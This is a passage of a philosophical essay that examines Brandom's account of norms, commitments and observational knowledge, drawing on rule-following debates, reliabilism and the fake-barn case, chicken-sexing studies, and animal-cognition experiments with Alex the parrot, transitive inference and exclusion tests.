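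Kripke and Crispin Wright had also appealed to the community, holding roughly that a speaker is right when her answers agree with those of the other members. Brandom objects that a community doesn't literally assess anything, because only its members do. He also objects that if the community's acceptance makes an answer correct, the community can't make a mistake, so the problem of the man who forgets to carry recurs when everyone forgets. Brandom therefore appeals to individuals who assess one another, with no one's assessment being final.

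### What did Emma punish John for?

Sanctioning is also something people do, so Brandom's own arguments can be turned against his account. *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, a paper defending Brandom, reports that critics usually present this difficulty as a dilemma, and traces the dilemma to Gideon Rosen's "Who Makes the Rules around Here?" (1997). If practical attitudes are only dispositions, they can account for regularity but not normativity. If they are already normative, Brandom has explained norms in terms of norms. According to Hattiangadi, Rosen argues that we cannot make sense of the claim that taking something to be correct comes before its being correct and makes it so.

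Hattiangadi works out the first possibility with two members of a community that has no language yet. John points at something and makes the noise "That's red". Emma attributes a commitment to him, which at this stage means only that she becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances but not others. Later she hits him. She may have attributed a commitment to say "That's not blue", or one to say "That's not grue", where "grue" applies to green things examined before a certain date and to other things if they are blue. Emma can't settle this by thinking that John must say "not blue", because she can't yet think anything. If her disposition settles it, Brandom has accepted the kind of account he rejected.

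Suppose instead that Emma hits John *because* she takes him to have said something that commits him to "not blue". Then her assessment has a content and can be correct or incorrect. Something must determine which inferences it should be judged by. If a rule that Emma grasps determines this, we can ask whether she has grasped the rule correctly, and the regress of rules begins again.

Replacing beatings with exclusion from the festival doesn't obviously help. If John isn't allowed to attend but turns up anyway, the others must treat this as wrong. If they beat him, the explanation still ends in a disposition. If they take away another of his rights, we then need to explain what it is to lose that right.

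Brandom can't explain commitments by comparing them with money, though the comparison also seems natural. Nobody finds it mysterious that people make certain pieces of paper into money by treating them as money, but Hattiangadi points out that they already have beliefs and intentions about the paper. Brandom can't assume these, since his theory is supposed to explain how beliefs and intentions get their contents.

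*Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* similarly concludes that Brandom's explanation of norms by attitudes fails to distinguish norms from regularities of behaviour. Fodor and Lepore's objection about grasping the rule for "and" also has more force here. Brandom could answer it for equivalent rules, but plus and quus license different conclusions about 68 and 57 and only happen to agree on the sums that someone has done. This is less of a problem for Fodor, since he doesn't rely on norms to explain content.

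### Norms all the way down

Brandom replies that he never meant to explain norms in non-normative terms. On his view, Emma's assessment of John is itself subject to assessment, as is the assessment of her assessment, and we never reach a level of plain behaviour that makes all the rest correct. He offers an account of how different norms depend on one another, and of which structure of norms gives people's noises a content.

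On this reading, Brandom takes the notion of a social norm as primitive and builds a theory of meaning from it. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes the project this way, though it counts the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* among the book's most unsatisfactory parts. Hattiangadi agrees that the description fits most of the book, but she objects that Brandom then can't claim to have met the demands set by Wittgenstein's arguments, which he says he aims to meet. John McDowell, who also takes norms as basic, argues that the regress of rules rests on a false picture of thoughts as things that just stand there until someone interprets them. Brandom gives no such argument, so on this reading he seems to have set the problem aside without solving it.

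Some of his other remarks fit badly with taking norms as primitive. In 1997 he replied to critics that creatures without language could treat each other's behaviour as correct or incorrect "by beating each other with sticks as punishment", which sounds like an account of where norms come from.

A different defence appeals to the interpreter. We describe Emma and John as undertaking and attributing commitments, and according to our description their own activity, rather than ours, gives their noises content. Hattiangadi compares this with Donald Davidson's view that we have to apply our own standards of reasoning to make sense of what foreign speakers say. But Emma and John belong to a model of how a community without concepts could acquire them. If we have to attribute commitments to Emma and John before their practice has any, then the explicit norms of people who talk come before the implicit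 norms of creatures who don't, which is the reverse of the order Brandom wanted.

I think this objection is right about the model but is weaker against the general idea, because we may need our own standards to *find out* what Emma is doing even if what she is doing doesn't depend on us. The larger difficulty is that another interpreter could describe her as punishing John by the standard of "grue". Brandom needs a reason to prefer our interpretation other than that it is ours.

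In his 2018 lectures, Brandom says that people who make normative claims are doing something quite different from representing or describing how the world is. If so, when Dora says that Ann is committed to "The ball is red", she is holding Ann to that claim, not reporting a fact that a more careful study of Ann's behaviour would reveal. That explains why a list of Ann's dispositions never seems to amount to a commitment. But if Dora holds the improved parrot to "That's coloured" and Ben thinks this is silly, they seem to disagree, and we still need to know what would make one of them right.

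### Speaking from inside a rule

Jaroslav Peregrin, a philosopher who defends an account close to Brandom's in *Inferentialism: Why Rules Matter* (2014), distinguishes two uses of a sentence such as "You can't go in without a leaf." An anthropologist can use it to describe a rule that the people around a hut accept, and may then enter the hut without a leaf when nobody is looking. A member of the community uses the same words to support the rule.

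A description of everyone's behaviour might include everything the anthropologist wants to say, but it still couldn't do what the member does, just as describing a mother's wishes is not the same as her telling her child to come inside. So norms might resist reduction even though the world contains nothing strange. For Peregrin, a rule exists only because people keep taking this attitude to it, correct one another and accept correction.

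This seems to be the best version of "norms all the way down", because it explains why the reduction fails. But it leaves open which rule Emma supports when she hits John. Peregrin can rightly say that speakers who already share a language don't have this doubt about each other, but Hattiangadi asked about creatures that don't yet have a language.

Hannah Ginsborg looks for the missing element in the individual. In "Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules" (2011), she considers a child who has learnt to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 but can't state the rule of adding two. When the child says "42" after "40", she is disposed to say it and also takes it to be appropriate, to fit what she has been doing so far. Ginsborg calls this normativity *primitive* because the child takes "42" to fit without first grasping a rule it conforms to. On her account, to mean plus is to be disposed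 to give the sum and to take one's answers to be appropriate in this primitive sense, whereas someone who meant quus would take 5 to be the appropriate answer to 68 + 57.

Ginsborg's proposal doesn't require a rule that the child consults or a community that punishes her. It also suggests a difference between the child and the improved parrot, which may say "coloured" only because it has been rewarded with seeds for doing so, without any sense that "coloured" fits "red".

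But the man who forgets to carry presumably feels that 115 fits, so a sense of appropriateness isn't enough to make him wrong. Taking "42" to fit the earlier numbers may also already be a judgment about them. If it is, Ginsborg's explanation of how anyone comes to judge relies on a judgment. She answers that the attitude is primitive. This is consistent, but she is asking the reader to accept the attitude without further explanation, much as Brandom asks the reader to accept norms.

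### What a dispositionalist can say

Hattiangadi thinks Brandom dismisses dispositions too quickly, and there is a good case for them. The man who says 115 has other dispositions too. If he does the sum again slowly, or counts out marbles, or a friend points to the second column, he will say that he forgot to carry the one. Simon Blackburn suggested in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984) looking at these extended dispositions, which include dispositions to check an answer and withdraw it. On this view, 115 is a mistake because the man would withdraw it himself.

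It is hard to say which dispositions count as correcting. The man might also give up a right answer because he was tired, or because a bully told him to. If we count only the changes that bring him closer to the sum, we have assumed that he means plus. A dispositionalist can describe checking without assuming this, for example as repeating the procedure and comparing the results, and for most people this probably does lead to the sum. It doesn't for a man who repeats his error every time and ignores his friends, though it isn't obvious that such a man means plus.

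In a 1990 paper on Kripke's problem, Millikan replaces dispositions with history, using the hoverfly as an example. To intercept a female, a male hoverfly must turn through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. No male has encountered every possible angle, so the flies' past turns also fit a quus-like rule that sends them the wrong way at some untried angle. But the males that reproduced did so because their turns took them to females, and the geometry of interception explains why those turns worked. A fly that turned the wrong way at an untried angle would fail to do what its mechanism is for, even if every fly would fail in the same way.

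This is a strong reply to the gerrymandering objection, because the rule that explains past success can be simpler than some of the rules that merely fit it. It may work for the improved parrot too. The bird got its seeds because "coloured" followed "red", regardless of the trial number, so when it fell silent on trial 301 it failed to do what its training was for. But the function of a learnt response is not a commitment, and the bird owes nobody an explanation for its silence.

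Commitments also go beyond what the speaker is disposed to do. In Dora's score, Ann was committed to the claim that the ball was Priya's, though Ann was not disposed to say so. To explain this commitment, a dispositionalist has to look at the dispositions of the people who keep score.

Brandom writes that a scorekeeper treats one claim as following from another by adopting "a consequential scorekeeping regularity". A dispositionalist can take this wording literally and say that a commitment is a pattern of dispositions spread over a group. The group's members are disposed to challenge certain claims, to stop relying on speakers who can't answer, to give up claims of their own, and to object when someone makes a bad challenge. Emma's dispositions can then distinguish "blue" from "grue", because what she would punish after the date in the definition of "grue" is already a fact about her.

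Hattiangadi ends by recommending a new look at dispositionalism, because she says it would provide a foundation for Brandom's theory of content if it can meet Wittgenstein's demands. This matters for the argument about the parrot, because someone could accept both inferentialism and regularism. They could hold that a response must have a place in inference to be a judgment, and that having such a place consists in complicated facts about what people tend to do.

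The remaining disagreement is about "ought". Hattiangadi describes content as normative in at least the sense that there are truths about when someone uses a word correctly. A dispositionalist might be able to account for such truths, since a map can be accurate or inaccurate without anyone owing anything. But when Ann asserts that the ball is scarlet, she is supposed to *owe* a reason to those who challenge her. The dispositionalist will say that her owing a reason consists in what other people would do if she gave none. Brandom will answer that they might all let her off, and she would still have owed one. He seems right about how we use the word "owe", but owing may still be nothing more than a wider set of dispositions, including the disposition to agree, on reflection, that they shouldn't have let her off.

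### Behaviour as evidence

Suppose the trainer now teaches the parrot to say "No, red" after any mistake, to squawk at other birds that say "green" after "red", and to fall silent when someone opens the box and shows it a green scarf. Someone who explains commitment by dispositions should hold that each addition brings the bird closer to having a commitment. Brandom also thinks the additions matter, but in a different way.

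Brandom says that being interpretable, meaning that we could translate a group's noises into our language and converse with them, is a correct *criterion* of rationality but not yet an *account* of it. Litmus paper is a good test for acid, but turning it red isn't what makes something an acid. He also makes the "bold and potentially falsifiable" claim that any practices with the structure he describes will be interpretable in this way. So he can treat a good conversation as strong evidence of commitment and still deny that the commitment consists in the behaviour he observed.

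No test could show that a bird was following one rule and none of the alternatives, because any set of answers fits many rules. The same is true of a child's arithmetic test, so this is a poor reason to deny commitments to a parrot in particular, or to say that a language model only conforms to patterns. A tester can at least exclude the more likely alternatives. If the bird has only performed for its trainer, the tester can ask the trainer to leave the room. If it has heard "red" in only one voice, someone else can say the word. The tester can also use combinations of sentences that the bird hasn't practised.

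If Brandom is right, a tester also has to find out whether anyone holds the parrot to what it says, and whether the parrot changes what it says as a result. Studying how a man marched couldn't have shown that he had enlisted, since he might have marched just as well without enlisting. Similarly, if people began holding the parrot to what it says the day after the test, its test results would be the same, but on Brandom's account it might have acquired a commitment that it didn't have before.

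## Reliable believers who cannot give reasons

Some people seem to know things for which they can give no reason, even though a person who makes a claim is supposed to be able to give one. Brandom's main example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females for the egg industry. In the story he repeats in *Articulating Reasons*, chicken-sexers are nearly always right but don't know how they do it. They think they are responding to how the chicks look, but they are actually responding to how the chicks smell.

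Unlike the parrot, a chicken-sexer who says "It's male" can conclude that the chick will never lay eggs, and will take the claim back if it does. Her response has a place in inference, so Brandom can credit her with a belief, but she lacks a reason for holding it. *Reliabilism* is the view that a true belief is knowledge if the believer formed it in a reliable way, whether or not she can defend it. A reliabilist will therefore say that the chicken-sexer knows the chick is male.

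### What real chicken-sexers can say

People can know *that* they can do something without knowing *how* they do it. Real chicken-sexers know that they can tell males from females. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals who had done the job for 24 years on average. Their best accuracy averaged 99.4 per cent, at close to 1,000 chicks an hour, and they were "keenly aware of their performance levels". They had good reason to be, since their pay could depend on accuracy. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct answer and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so someone who was right 97 times in 100 would have lost eight cents on every hundred chicks.

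The sexers were also responding to something visible. Another professional, who had sorted 55 million chicks in 50 years, circled on a set of photographs the spot he looked at, a bump the size of a pinhead that is usually rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 pictures, many of rare and difficult types, to people who had never sexed a chick, and they got 60.5 per cent right. After about a minute with a page of instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, they got 84 per cent right. A group that repeated the test without the instructions did slightly worse the second time.

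The professionals scored only 72 per cent on the same pictures, and the beginners who had read the page tended to miss the same ones the professionals missed. Photographs have no smell, so these results count heavily against Brandom's version of the story. Professionals do better on live birds, which Biederman and Shiffrar attribute to the rarity of the types pictured and to a sexer's being able to squeeze a live chick to bring out the shape.

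The idea that sexers don't know how they do it has better support. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that they often say they have no idea how they decide, and quotes one sexer: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey thinks this is ordinary, since few people could say how they recognize a chair or a tiger either. But the trade as a whole had some knowledge of what to look for. According to Oregon State University's *Sexing chicks*, a researcher named Kojima examined 20,000 chicks and developed a guide to the forms and colours of the bumps.

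Philosophers have also treated the guesses made in blindsight as reports. Some people with damage to the main visual area of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess where a light is or which way a line slopes, they are right far more often than chance would allow. *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness* (deVries 2011) describes blindsight as accurate reports without sensory consciousness. But the patients typically take themselves to be guessing, and a guess isn't yet a report. There is also a dispute about whether they see nothing or have faint experiences that they hesitate to call seeing.

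In Brandom's imagined "super blindsight," a person finds herself convinced, rather than guessing, that there is a cross on her left. She is reliably right, but she has no visual experience of the cross and can't say why she believes it is there. The chicken-sexer who is highly accurate but has no idea that she is accurate is also imagined. Such cases can still test what knowledge requires, but real chicken-sexers provide no evidence that anyone is in this position.

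### Sellars's two hurdles

In sections 35 to 37 of his 1956 essay, Sellars asks what must be true of someone who says "This is green" for the report to express knowledge. He answers that the report must have authority and that the speaker must recognize that authority.

A report of something green has authority if other people can infer from it that something green is there. Sellars adds that making such a report can be correct simply because it is a kind of behaviour that a community reasonably encourages. A chicken-sexer easily meets this standard, and even a parrot's noise comes close, since people can draw conclusions from it.

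The other hurdle, which Sellars calls "the decisive one", is that the speaker must recognize the authority of her report. To do that, she must know that people who say "This is green" in standard conditions are reliably right. So she needs the concept of making a report and some concept of standard conditions, as well as the concept *green*. Sellars insists that she must know the general fact, and that know-how isn't enough. A chicken-sexer with no idea that she is reliable fails this test, so for Sellars she doesn't know that the chick is male. But he says little to defend the requirement, except that without it a report might express conviction and not knowledge. A reliabilist will reply that reliability already distinguishes the two.

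The requirement also seems to start a regress. Under it, a man called Jones can't know by looking that something is green unless he knows that his reports of green are reliable. He presumably learnt that from earlier cases in which he said "green" and the thing was green. But to know that those things were green, he already needed to know that his reports were reliable, which would have taken still earlier cases, and so on.

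Sellars stops the regress by separating what Jones knows now from what he knew during the earlier cases. Jones must now be able to cite those cases as evidence that he is reliable, but he need not have known at the time that the things were green. His early utterances of "This is green" could have been mere trained responses. Once he has enough concepts, he can look back on those utterances and count them as evidence.

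Rosa, a trainee chicken-sexer, is in a similar position. The professionals in the interviews had learnt by sorting live birds while experts checked their work. They estimated that they took 2.4 months on average to reach 95 per cent accuracy. When Rosa says "male" in her first week, she is hardly doing better than chance, and she doesn't know that the chick is male even when she is right. A year later, she can cite her long record as a reason to trust her judgment.

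Rosa's case is easier than Jones's, because she understood "male" from the start and had experts to tell her when she was right. Jones has to remember that certain things were green, although he had no concept of green when he saw them. This is possible, just as a woman can remember a man in a blue cap who came to the door when she was two, and realize only now that he was delivering the post. A more serious problem is that hardly anyone remembers learning colour words. Most people who trust their own colour reports do so because other people agree with them, not because they can cite early successes. Sellars could also count agreement as evidence, but he would then need to explain how Jones first came to recognize it.

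Sellars thinks the objection also rests on a mistake about what it means to say that someone knows something. When we call Jones's state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not describing it empirically. So there need not have been a moment in his childhood when an inner episode of knowing first took place.

Observation reports provide the evidence for general claims but depend on general knowledge for their authority, so observation isn't a foundation in the usual sense. Sellars holds that empirical knowledge is rational because it can correct itself and put any claim in doubt, "though not all at once".

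### Letting someone else vouch for the report

Brandom keeps the requirement of authority but doesn't require the speaker to recognize that authority. In *Articulating Reasons* he imagines an archaeologist who can usually tell Toltec from Aztec pottery just by looking at a fragment. She doesn't trust these beliefs and waits for laboratory tests before publishing. But her colleagues have noticed over the years that the tests nearly always confirm them.

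Before the tests are done, Dora, one of these colleagues, can say that the archaeologist knows a fragment is Toltec. Čukljević (2021) explains in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge* that Dora then treats the archaeologist as committed and entitled to the claim, and accepts the claim herself. These three attitudes correspond to the traditional requirements that knowledge be believed, justified and true. The archaeologist is entitled to the claim because she is reliable, and Dora recognizes this by endorsing the inference "She believes it's Toltec, so it's Toltec". Dora doesn't have to state the inference, but she must be willing to rely on it. As the scorekeeper, she supplies the recognition of reliability that Sellars demanded from the speaker.

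The example is unclear because the archaeologist may not believe that the fragment is Toltec. If she sets her first impression aside until the tests come back, she resembles John in the tie shop, who still feels inclined to call a tie green but doesn't endorse the claim. She would then have only a reliable hunch, which isn't knowledge on Brandom's account or anyone else's. Horsey describes a similar habit among bird-watchers, who can identify a distant bird by its general look, or "jizz", but usually want to verify it. Brandom needs someone who is convinced but has no reason to think herself reliable. A person with super blindsight is convinced, though it's unclear how long she could be right about crosses on her left without noticing that she was.

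If there could be such a person, Brandom's verdict seems better than Sellars's. When Dora says that the archaeologist knows, she is recommending the archaeologist as a source, and someone can be an excellent source without knowing that she is one. Sellars's requirement fits the different question of whether the speaker can defend her own claim.

### Why a whole community could not be like this

Brandom concludes that knowledge without reasons is possible in isolated cases but couldn't be all the knowledge a community has. Suppose everyone in a village had super blindsight about everything, and nobody could give a reason for any claim or treat one claim as a reason for another. Like the community that never reasoned with its three sentences, the villagers would apply no concepts on Brandom's account, so they would have no beliefs or knowledge. None of them could supply the missing recognition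 either, because that also takes an inference.

The argument depends on the requirement that a belief have a place in inference. A follower of Dretske, who attributes beliefs on the basis of information and learning, will say that the villagers know a good deal. Even if we accept the requirement, the argument rules out little. Suppose that people in a second village reason about what follows from what they see. They say "It's male, so it won't lay" and rely on each other's reports, but nobody has ever thought about why anyone's eyesight should be trusted. These people have beliefs, and they endorse inferences from one another's reports to the facts. Brandom's argument is compatible with all their observations being knowledge that the observers can't give reasons for. So he has shown that a community needs reasoning, but not that most of its observers must be able to defend their reports.

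### How reliable is a man who looks at a barn?

A chicken-sexer who works alone, and whom nobody has ever checked, raises a further problem. If her belief is knowledge only when a scorekeeper attributes knowledge to her, she doesn't know the sex of her chicks. Čukljević thinks it more plausible, and closer to Brandom's intention, that it is enough for someone to be *able* to attribute the knowledge. But a scorekeeper could rightly vouch for her only if she were in fact reliable, so her reliability alone seems to make her belief knowledge. Brandom would deny that she has any particular degree of reliability until someone decides which cases to count.

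Brandom argues for this with an example from Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist. A man driving through the country looks at a barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. He is right, but he doesn't know that the area is full of fake barns, which are fronts that look like barns from the road. Goldman holds that the man doesn't know he is looking at a barn, because he would have believed the same thing in front of a fake. Brandom agrees. The man's eyes, his brain and the barn are as they would be if there were no fakes, so whether he knows depends partly on what else is nearby.

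It then matters how large the neighbourhood is. Suppose that the man calls anything that looks like a barn a barn, and that the numbers are as follows (they are invented):

| Region | Things that look like barns | Real barns | How often he would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| State | 100,000 | 99,001 | 99% |
| Country | 1,000,000 | 99,001 | 9.9% |

All 999 of the state's fake barns are in the county, and there are no real barns outside the state. The man is in the county, the state and the country at the same time. His way of forming beliefs is very unreliable if we count barns in the county, very reliable if we count barns in the state, and unreliable again if we count barns in the country.

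Each of these percentages is an objective fact, but Brandom argues that no fact about the man or his surroundings makes one of them the true measure of his reliability. Someone has to choose a *reference class*, the set of cases in which to count how often he is right. For Brandom, scorekeepers do this when they decide which inferences to endorse. Dora, who has the county in mind, won't infer "It's a barn" from "He believes it's a barn", while Ben, who has the state in mind, will. Čukljević points out that they don't contradict each other, because Dora's inference has an extra premise about where the man is, and an extra premise can make a good material inference bad.

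That leaves it unclear whether the man knows. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, calls an explanation "pragmatist" if it gives the rules for classifying things without specifying what a thing must be like to belong to the class. Brandom's account seems to be of this kind. It gives rules for when Dora and Ben may attribute knowledge, but if one of them attributes it to the man and the other doesn't, it doesn't determine which of them is right.

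A reliabilist can reply that every probability needs a reference class. When a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack, the result depends on whether she compares him with all men, men of his age or men of his age who smoke, but this doesn't show that heart attacks depend on norms. The facts may also favour one class over the others. The man was driving around the county that afternoon and might easily have stopped in front of a fake barn, whereas he couldn't have reached a barn 300 miles away. "Easily" is vague, but that doesn't mean scorekeepers are free to choose what it covers.

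Zalabardo also argues that Brandom's problem doesn't undermine an account on which knowledge requires a belief to track the truth, where tracking is a matter of conditional probabilities. The general idea is to ask how likely the man is to believe that there is a barn if there is one, and how likely he is to believe it if there isn't. Among things that look like barns, the answers are the same in all three regions:

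P(he believes it's a barn | it's a barn) = 1

P(he believes it's a barn | it's a fake) = 1

The proportion of real barns no longer matters, just as the mix of objects in the room didn't affect the parrot's two rates. Since the man can't tell a barn from a fake, he doesn't track the truth about barns in any of the regions.

This answer is stable, but it may rule out too much knowledge. Nobody on the road can tell a good fake from a real barn, so nobody there would ever know by looking that something was a barn, even where there were no fakes. To avoid this, the reliabilist has to ask what might have stood in that spot if the barn had not. In the county it might well have been a fake, and elsewhere in the state it would probably have been a field, which the man wouldn't have called a barn. The reliabilist still has to choose which possibilities to count, but the choice is smaller than Brandom's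 table suggests. Brandom is right that "reliable" is incomplete until someone says where and compared with what. But he hasn't shown that specifying these requires norms, since facts about the man's route may be enough.

### Whether a reporter has to see anything

John McDowell objects that Brandom's two-ply account of observation leaves out experience. People normally say "That's red" because they see something red, but the account includes only a reliable response and its place in inference. By that standard, someone with super blindsight observes just as well as someone who can see.

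Part of McDowell's objection, as Čukljević reports it, is that knowledge is inferential whenever its justification depends on an inference, even if the person never drew one. To show that the chicken-sexer's belief is knowledge, Dora has to cite the inference from the sexer's belief to the fact, so McDowell concludes that the sexer's knowledge isn't observational. Brandom replies that how someone came by a belief also matters to its justification. A person who says "I can see it" or "I remember it" is indicating what kind of process produced the belief, not offering a premise. Brandom adds that the disagreement is mainly verbal, since he and McDowell both distinguish beliefs reached by reasoning from beliefs that came directly. Čukljević finds this too conciliatory, because it lets McDowell keep his claim that Brandom's observers depend on inference.

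The other part of the objection concerns content, and Čukljević rightly thinks it is stronger. McDowell holds that in perception the world itself is open to us, and that experience already involves concepts. Someone who sees a red scarf has the fact that it is red in view, and her judgment is answerable to that fact. A chicken-sexer of the kind Brandom describes has no such fact in view, only a conviction that arises when she is presented with a chick. According to McDowell, such convictions have no empirical content, so they aren't observational beliefs.

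Brandom answers that inference gives the sexer's claim its conceptual content, and her reliable response to male chicks makes that content empirical. He thinks sensations help to causally explain how reports come about, but don't explain what the reports mean or why speakers are entitled to them. In his essay on the two-ply account, he says that a trained physicist who looks into a bubble chamber can observe mu mesons, a kind of subatomic particle, if she reports them without inference. If someone challenges her, she can fall back on the claim that there is a hooked trail in the chamber as her reason. On this view, what people can observe depends on what they can reliably report, and observation requires no special look or feeling.

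deVries, who disagrees with McDowell about experience, also calls Brandom's neglect of it a serious shortcoming. He points out that some mistakes come from carelessness, while others happen to people who look as carefully as anyone could. To explain illusions of the latter kind, he thinks, we need sense impressions that occur even when things are not as they appear. A theory of the senses also helps to settle which reports are observations. We can see that an ice cube is pink but not that it is cold, although someone could learn to say "It's cold" reliably at the sight of one.

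These points show that Brandom's account of perception is incomplete, but they don't refute his account of judgment. Even deVries holds that sense impressions don't justify particular claims about the world, so Brandom could add them to his causal account of perception without changing anything else.

Adding something to the causal story can't answer McDowell's objection about content, but the objection has less force against a single chicken-sexer than against a whole community. When real sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. A sexer who felt only a conviction could still mean what everyone else means by "male", because other people can see what settles the matter. If nobody had ever seen anything, and everyone just had convictions that turned out right, it is much less obvious that their words would be about colours and chicks as we know them. Brandom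 has to say that they would be, provided the people reasoned with their words and responded reliably to the right things.

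## Animals and infants that respond and infer without language

The chicken-sexer can reason about her claim even if she can't defend it. Infants too young to talk and some animals also seem to draw conclusions, and they can't defend a claim either. Brandom makes his case with an imagined parrot trained to make one noise, but Alex, the best-known real parrot, could do much more.

### What Alex could answer

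Alex was an African Grey parrot who by the mid-1980s could use English words for more than 80 objects. He could name an object's colour or shape, depending on which he was asked about. Irene Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, set him a harder task. A tester showed him two objects and asked either "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to reply with the name of a category: colour, shape or material (which he called "mah-mah", from "matter"). If the objects were a yellow rawhide pentagon and a grey wooden pentagon, the right answer to "What's same?" was "shape".

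Alex learnt this by watching two people. One questioned the other, handed over the objects for a right answer and scolded them for a wrong one. Then the two swapped roles, and Alex could join in. All the training objects were red, green or blue, triangular or square, and wooden or rawhide. The tests, which ran from February 1984 to April 1986, used new pairs of objects. Some differed only slightly from the training objects, and others included objects such as pink woollen pompoms, whose colour or material he had no word for.

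An animal can sometimes pick up the answer from cues given by the person asking the question. The tests of Alex guarded against this by using testers who had never trained him on same and different. A student who took no part in the testing chose the questions and shuffled them among others about numbers, names and colours, so that Alex couldn't predict the next question. The principal trainer sat in a corner with her back to him and repeated aloud what she heard him say. Because she didn't know which objects he was looking at, she couldn't mishear his reply as the right answer just because she expected it. The tester could still see the objects, so these controls make cueing unlikely but don't rule it out.

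| Pairs shown | First answers correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training objects | 69 of 99 (69.7%) | 33% |
| Unfamiliar objects or combinations | 79 of 96 (82.3%) | 33% |
| Probes with two correct answers | 49 of 55 (89.1%) | 67% |

The chance figures favour a sceptic, because they assume that Alex chose among only three words. He did better with unfamiliar objects, perhaps because he was given the objects as rewards and liked having something new to chew.

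The probes tested whether Alex listened to the question. In the ordinary trials he could have looked for the one category that stood out, such as the only one in which the objects matched, and named it regardless of the question. In a probe, the tester might show him a yellow wooden triangle and a blue one and ask "What's same?" A parrot using that shortcut would answer "colour", the only category that differs and so the only wrong answer. Alex usually avoided it. Pepperberg (1988), in a later study, *Comprehension of “absence” by an African Grey parrot*, reports that he learnt to say "none" when asked "What's same?" about two objects with nothing in common, or "What's different?" about two identical ones.

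The rival explanation is that Alex had learnt a set of associations. An experiment described by Blaisdell and Cook (2005) gives this some support. Two pigeons learnt to peck one key when two pictures were identical and another when they were different. With new pictures the birds were right about 60 to 65 per cent of the time, but there was also plenty of evidence that they had learnt about particular pictures. Alex can't have depended on particular objects, given his scores with new ones. He may still have learnt that after the sound "same", if the objects match in colour, saying "color" earns a reward. Pepperberg grants that he arguably learnt a conditional discrimination of this general kind, in which one cue determines how to respond to another. But to learn an association with *any* match in colour, he must already be able to pick out colour in general, which is much of the ability that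 the explanation was supposed to do without.

For Brandom, the important question is what Alex could do with his answers. Each answer was about two objects in front of him, and nobody tested whether he took anything to follow from "shape" or would withdraw it on learning something else. The probes come closest to testing this, since a category can't be both what is the same and what is different about two objects, and Alex's answers were mostly consistent with that. But two separately trained responses, one for each question, would produce the same consistency. Taken at face value, the experiment shows impressive classification and at most a hint of sensitivity to incompatibility, but it doesn't show sensitivity to consequence.

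### Choosing B over D

Experiments on transitive inference test for consequence more directly. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In the usual design, an animal learns about five items in pairs, getting food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers it new pairs. The crucial pair is B and D, because choosing either one brought food in one training pair but not in the other, whereas choosing A always brought food and choosing E never did.

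The first experiment on transitive inference in animals used squirrel monkeys. After learning the four pairs, the monkeys chose correctly across all ten possible pairs about as often as four-year-old children did, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*. Researchers have since reported some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species.

That is a lot of species, and some investigators suspect a simpler mechanism. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes one called value transfer. An item gains value when choosing it brings food, and some of that value rubs off on the item beside it. B sat beside A, which always paid, while D sat beside C, which paid only some of the time. To see how this could work, suppose that an item's own value is the proportion of its appearances in which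 it was the right choice, and that it also gains a fifth of the value of the item that beat it (the fifth is invented):

V(A) = 1

V(B) = 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70

V(C) = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.64

V(D) = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 ≈ 0.63

V(E) = 0 + 0.2 × 0.63 ≈ 0.13

An animal that always takes the more valuable item will choose B over D and get the other nine pairs right, without having related any two pairs to each other.

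This version of the explanation predicts that if the experimenter shows D with E nine times as often as D with C, D's own value rises to 0.9 and the animal should now prefer D to B. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* cites an experiment in which animals given extra training of this kind still chose B. The same paper adds that more complicated models based on reward do match animals' choices well, so association remains a possible explanation. It looks like the right one for honey bees, which showed no preference between B and D after their training. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* explains their choices by the value each item had acquired.

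A monkey that chooses B over D seems sensitive to consequence, because its choice depends on combining what it learnt about B and C with what it learnt about C and D. It might do this by picturing the items in a row and seeing which comes first. That wouldn't disqualify it by Brandom's standard, which requires only practical know-how. But the experiment doesn't test whether the monkey is sensitive to incompatibility, because nothing the monkey learns counts against anything it had accepted before.

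### The cup next to the empty one

An exclusion test is meant to show whether an animal can infer one possibility by ruling out another. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* describes the standard version. An experimenter hides food under one of two cups, out of the animal's sight, then briefly lifts the empty cup and lets the animal choose. The animal may choose the other cup because it reasons "It's here or there, and it isn't here, so it's there," but it would make the same choice if it simply avoided any cup it had seen to be empty.

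A version with four cups better distinguishes reasoning by exclusion from merely avoiding the empty cup. The experimenter hides one reward in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance. A subject that merely avoids the empty cup will choose at random among the other three and pick the certain cup a third of the time, whereas one that reasons by exclusion should pick it every time.

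*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* describes an intermediate possibility, suggested by the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey, that animals and young infants use a "minimal model". An animal using this model imagines one place where the food could be and then treats its guess as a fact. Faced with the four cups, it would be as confident about its guess in the second pair as about the certain cup, so it should choose the certain cup about half the time.

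Children aged two and a half fail the four-cup test. The Harvard Gazette (2019) reported that Griffin, another of Pepperberg's grey parrots, passed it and did better than five-year-olds. To test whether he had learnt a rule about position, such as "choose the cup next to the empty one", the researchers added trials that forced him to gamble. His success shows that a parrot can pass the test, but he is one bird with long experience of experiments, so it is weak evidence of what parrots usually do.

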